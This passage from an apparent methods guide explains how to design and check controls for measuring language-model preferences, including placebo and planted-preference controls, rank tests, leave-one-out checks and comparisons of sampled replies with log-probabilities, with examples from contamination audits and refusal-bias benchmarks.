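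In the fifth model, Gemma-4, the best setting overturned 10.6% of answers. When rerun, the same setting overturned 1.7%, about as many as the placebo note, so Kumar and Chopra did not count the first result. The highest result from a search over many settings will usually look like an effect, even if there is none.

Removing the direction for a verified source made OLMo-2 agree with wrong sources 65.9 points less often. As a further control, the researchers removed a direction for the model's general assistant persona. This made almost no difference in three other models but reduced OLMo-2's agreement by 70.1 points. The researchers could not separate the two effects, so they left OLMo-2 out of their causal claim.

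Preference studies can use similar checks. Researchers can shuffle the "tuned" and "control" labels across runs, replace "You love owls" with an equally long statement about something else, or compare two answers that the training data treated alike. The gap between two control runs with different random seeds is especially informative because it shows how large a gap chance alone produces.

A negative control has to be able to fail. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tests whether a model has seen a published exam question by comparing its accuracy on the published wording with its accuracy on fresh rewrites. One of the paper's checks treats each version of a question as the original in turn and averages the results. That average is zero for any data, so the check can only catch programming mistakes. The paper's real negative control is a set of new questions that no model can have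 seen. If a model does better on the first version of these questions than on the rewrites, the rewrites are probably harder.

Some measures fail in the opposite way because they can't be zero. For example, the average gap for text scored under the prompt that produced it is positive whenever the prompt changes the output at all.

If a negative control shows a gap, the first thing to do is look for the cause, such as a letter bias or an extra sentence in one condition. When no repair is possible, the researcher can subtract the unwanted gap, but has to carry its uncertainty along. Opoku and Banahene do this with intervals. With the measured gap between *L* and *U*, and the negative control's gap between *L_c* and *U_c*, the corrected gap lies between:

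*L* − *U_c* − ρ and *U* − *L_c* + ρ

Here ρ is an allowance for differences between the negative control and the real case. The researcher has to choose it before seeing the results, since a large enough ρ makes any gap disappear.

### 4. Whether a planted preference shows up

A measure may pass every negative control only because it is insensitive. A positive control is a case with a planted preference that the measure should detect. In the running example, the company could fine-tune another copy on text that openly favours emerald, then check that the gap rises. Planting preferences of several sizes also shows the smallest one the measure can detect.

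Opoku and Banahene planted exposure rather than a preference. They trained two small models on arithmetic problems and either included or left out the published wording of half of their 120 test questions. They used ten random seeds for each condition. The table shows how much the published wording's advantage over the rewrites rose.

| Model | Rise | 95% interval | Seeds with a rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
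| SmolLM2-360M | 2.0 points | 0.6 to 3.4 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.3 points | −1.8 to 10.4 | 7 of 10 |

The test clearly detected the exposure only in SmolLM2, although the estimate for Qwen was twice as large. Qwen's results varied about four times as much from run to run. If a later study of this Qwen model found no advantage in ten runs, that would not be enough to conclude that there was none.

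The chance of detection also depends on how strict the rule is. With 200 questions and a ten-point advantage, the researchers' main interval excluded zero in at least 95% of simulated audits. Their full rule also requires the interval corrected for the negative control to exclude zero, and it flagged the same advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits. A rule this strict allows almost no false claims, but it also rejects most true ones.

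Positive controls can fail because of how the researcher planted the effect. In a later experiment, Opoku and Banahene leaked multiple-choice science questions to a model, each followed by its options and a line such as "Answer: A". Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. The scoring compared the probabilities of the options' full texts, without showing the options as a list. The model had evidently learned to favour whichever option came first, and picked it 68% of the time. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, had fallen normally and did not reveal the problem. When the researchers instead leaked each question with the text of its correct answer, accuracy rose by 49 points on leaked questions relative to unleaked ones.

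The audit still missed the leak. Accuracy on the rewritten questions rose by 51 points because they kept the wording of the options, so the gap between published and rewritten questions was −2 points, which hid the whole effect. When arithmetic problems were fully reworded, four models gained an average of 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 on rewrites they had never seen, so comparing the two shows only about 6 of the 25 points.

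Preference studies run the same risk when the control answer is closely related to the target, as green is to emerald. If planting a preference raises the score of neither answer, the problem may be the form of the answer. For example, the training text may contain "emeralds" while the measure scores "Emerald". If a measure has never detected a planted preference, a null result from it is not evidence that the model has no preference.

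### 5. Where the target ranks among the controls

Training moves the probabilities of most answers somewhat, so the fact that the target rose is weak evidence by itself. The rank test checks whether it rose more than comparable answers did. It computes the gain of the target and of every control in the same way, then:

p = (1 + number of controls that gained at least as much as the target) / (1 + number of controls)

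If training did nothing special to the target, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and *p* is the chance that it would rank at least this high. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the number of controls limits how small *p* can be. With three controls, the smallest possible *p* is 1/4, however large the gain. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 controls, and with 30 the minimum is 1/31, or about 0.03.

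In the running example, the gains net of the control run were +0.7 nats for green, +0.4 for emerald, −0.1 for blue and −0.4 for crimson. Emerald ranks second of four, so *p* is 2/4, or 0.5. If green were left out because emerald is a kind of green, emerald would rank first of three, but *p* would still be 0.33. The company needs to test more colours before this test can support its suspicion.

The test is valid only if the researcher chose the target without looking at the gains. If the company suspected emerald because somebody noticed its rise, its first place proves nothing, since the largest gainer among 31 colours always has a *p* of 1/31. The remedy is to fix the target and test it on new training runs. The controls should also be about as volatile as the target. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that the probabilities of already popular animals fluctuate more during training, so a popular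 target among obscure controls will come both first and last too often.

Testing several targets also makes a false positive more likely. With ten unrelated targets and 30 controls for each, at least one target will come first by luck about 28% of the time. Opoku and Banahene had this problem when they ran a rival method on ten combinations of model and exam. One combination gave a *p* of 0.017, which would be significant in a single test, but the usual correction for ten tests requires 0.005.

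Ranking the answers also can't show whether another pair of training runs would give the same result. To test this, one can apply the same idea to the runs. With five tuned and five control runs, there are 252 ways to divide the ten into two groups of five. If every tuned run has a larger gap than every control run, only one division is that extreme, so *p* is 1/252. With three runs of each kind, there are 20 divisions, so the smallest possible *p* is 0.05.

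### 6. Whether one control decides the answer

The procedure is to recompute the result once for each control, leaving that control out. The table shows the results for emerald's net gain, in nats, compared with the average of the other colours.

| Controls included | Average gain of the controls | Emerald's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| green, blue, crimson | +0.07 | +0.33 |
| blue, crimson | −0.25 | +0.65 |
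| green, crimson | +0.15 | +0.25 |
| green, blue | +0.30 | +0.10 |

Emerald stays ahead whichever control is left out, but its lead varies from 0.10 to 0.65 nats. With so few controls, the company could report the direction of the gap but not its size. This check also can't detect a fault that all the controls share, such as being more common words than the target.

Baseline prompts need the same check. Subtracting a baseline reverses a positive gap exactly when the baseline's own gap is larger. *Context-Triggered Associative Retrieval through Lexical Conditioning* (Wang, 2026) proves this rule for ranking an agent's stored experiences. Subtracting the baseline "The colour is" reversed emerald's lead over crimson in this way. Listing the gap after each candidate baseline shows which ones would reverse the result.

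Ansari checked the tuned models' preference for odd numbers between 1 and 100 by removing each model's most probable numbers. Removing the top two instead of only the first lowered the typical factor from 2.09 to 1.47, and removing the top three lowered it to 1.20. The models still preferred odd numbers, but a few favourite numbers accounted for most of the preference.

A single model can also determine an average. When Martorell and colleagues weighted models by how much people use them, the models seemed to refuse requests to grab power more often in Hindi and French than in English. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, carried 40% of the weight, and the effect largely disappeared without it.

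A control is most misleading when it adds more noise than the target. In the audit by Opoku and Banahene, SmolLM2-1.7B did 1.5 points better on published science questions than on rewrites, which is well within the margin of error. On the 40 new questions that served as a negative control, it did 8.8 points worse on the first version than on the rewrites, with a margin of error of 11 points. Subtracting the −8.8 as if it were exact makes the advantage of the published wording about 10 points, with an interval from 5 to 15, which looks like clear evidence of exposure. When the control's margin of error is included, the interval contains zero. A control needs to be measured about as precisely as the target, so Opoku and Banahene recommend a negative control with at least as many questions as the audit.

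### 7. Whether sampled answers agree with the log-probabilities

A log-probability describes one piece of text at one position, but users see whole replies, so the last check is to sample replies with the same prompt and compare their frequencies with the computed probabilities. Ansari did this with 5,000 replies from a small Qwen model. Among valid answers, the most probable number had a computed probability of 57.9% and a sampled frequency of 58.7%. Valid numbers made up 15.0% of the computed probability and 14.4% of the replies. These figures are close enough to trust the calculation, at least for this model and prompt.

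When the two disagree, the sampling settings are a common cause. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens that together make up, say, 95% of the probability. On one machine, this setting raised the same number's share from 57.9% to 79.9%. On another machine with the same model, the share rose from 58.1% to 68.3%, because tiny rounding differences changed which numbers were kept. An answer as rare as emerald, at 0.3%, might never appear.

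Even without such a cut, we would expect only about 30 emeralds and 18 crimsons in 10,000 replies from the tuned model. The difference of 12 has a standard error of about 7, so the sample could easily miss a gap that is plain in the log-probabilities. At the other extreme, the model may give one answer nearly every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) asked models to answer opinion surveys in the role of particular people. On more than half of the questions, a model playing the same person always gave the same answer. A choice rate of 0% or 100% can't show whether the second choice was nearly as likely, and in a forced choice a position lock can hold the rate at 50% despite a real gap.

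Sometimes both results are correct but measure different things. Opoku and Banahene found Phi-3-mini more confident in its answers to published science questions than to rewritten versions, but no more accurate on the published ones. The wording changed the log-probabilities but not which option had the highest probability. Kumar and Chopra warn against directly comparing their results for written answers with those for answer probabilities. Before any intervention, Qwen3.5 followed the wrong source in 42.7% of cases in an experiment that scored written answers and in 72.3% in one that scored probabilities.

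#### Differences that are positive by chance

A finite sample can't match the computed value exactly, so the size of the disagreement needs its own control. Ansari's overall measure of distance from an even spread was 0.708 when computed and 0.728 when sampled. Most of that difference is expected, because random unevenness in a sample usually adds to the distance.

*PowerBench* deals with the same problem. To measure whether a model treats two nationalities differently, Martorell and colleagues swap the nationalities in each request and count the verdicts that change. With *b* changes towards refusal and *c* away from it, the bias is (*b* − *c*) / (*b* + *c*), which averages zero if the model has no bias. Biases in opposite directions can cancel out across models, so the researchers also use the absolute value, which averages above zero even for an unbiased model. With four changes, that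 average is 0.375, and a split of three to one gives 0.5. With 100 changes, the average falls to about 0.08.

They therefore subtract the value expected by chance. For requests that would shift power between the American and Chinese sides, the models averaged 0.14 above chance (0.09 to 0.19). As a negative control, they swapped two neutral countries and got −0.004 (−0.04 to 0.04).

Ranges have the same flaw, and it gets worse with more categories. Even if a model treated eight languages identically, its refusal rates would differ somewhat by chance. To find the range expected by chance, Martorell and colleagues randomly reassigned each request's eight verdicts among the languages, thousands of times. On requests to make someone lose power, the odds ratio between the languages in which a model refused most and least often was 1.99 times what the shuffling produced. On the control requests,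 which shift no power, it was 1.65 times. So the models do treat languages unequally, but not only on requests about power.

The same method works for comparing samples with log-probabilities. The researcher draws many artificial samples from the computed probabilities, each as large as the real one, and records how much each differs from those probabilities. If the real sample differs more than 95% of the artificial ones do, chance alone is an unlikely explanation, and the first things to check are the sampling settings and alternative spellings.

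### Patterns of failure

| Pattern | Likely fault in the control | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target and control hold almost no probability, and the most probable token isn't an answer | Both are scored where the model is writing something else | Begin the reply for the model, then measure the total again |
| The sign differs between percentage points and nats | It started at a very different probability from the target | Match starting probabilities and state the scale in the claim |
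| Identical options, shuffled labels or a placebo give a gap | It lacks some feature of the test condition, such as a position or an extra sentence | Add the feature to the control, or subtract the gap with its uncertainty |
| A planted preference raises target and control equally | It is too closely related to the target | Add a more distant control |
| A planted preference raises neither | Neither answer is scored in the form the model learned | Plant the preference in the form that the score reads |
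| The target rose, but so did many controls | There are too few controls, or several are relatives of the target | Add unrelated controls, or claim only a shift in the whole group |
| Leaving out one control changes the sign | It is unusual or imprecisely measured | Measure it better, add others and report both results |
| Log-probabilities show a gap and samples don't | It is as rare as the target, or the sampling settings cut both off | Take more samples without a cut-off, in both orders for a forced choice |
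| Every absolute difference or range is positive | The comparison is with zero instead of chance | Shuffle the labels and subtract the average result |
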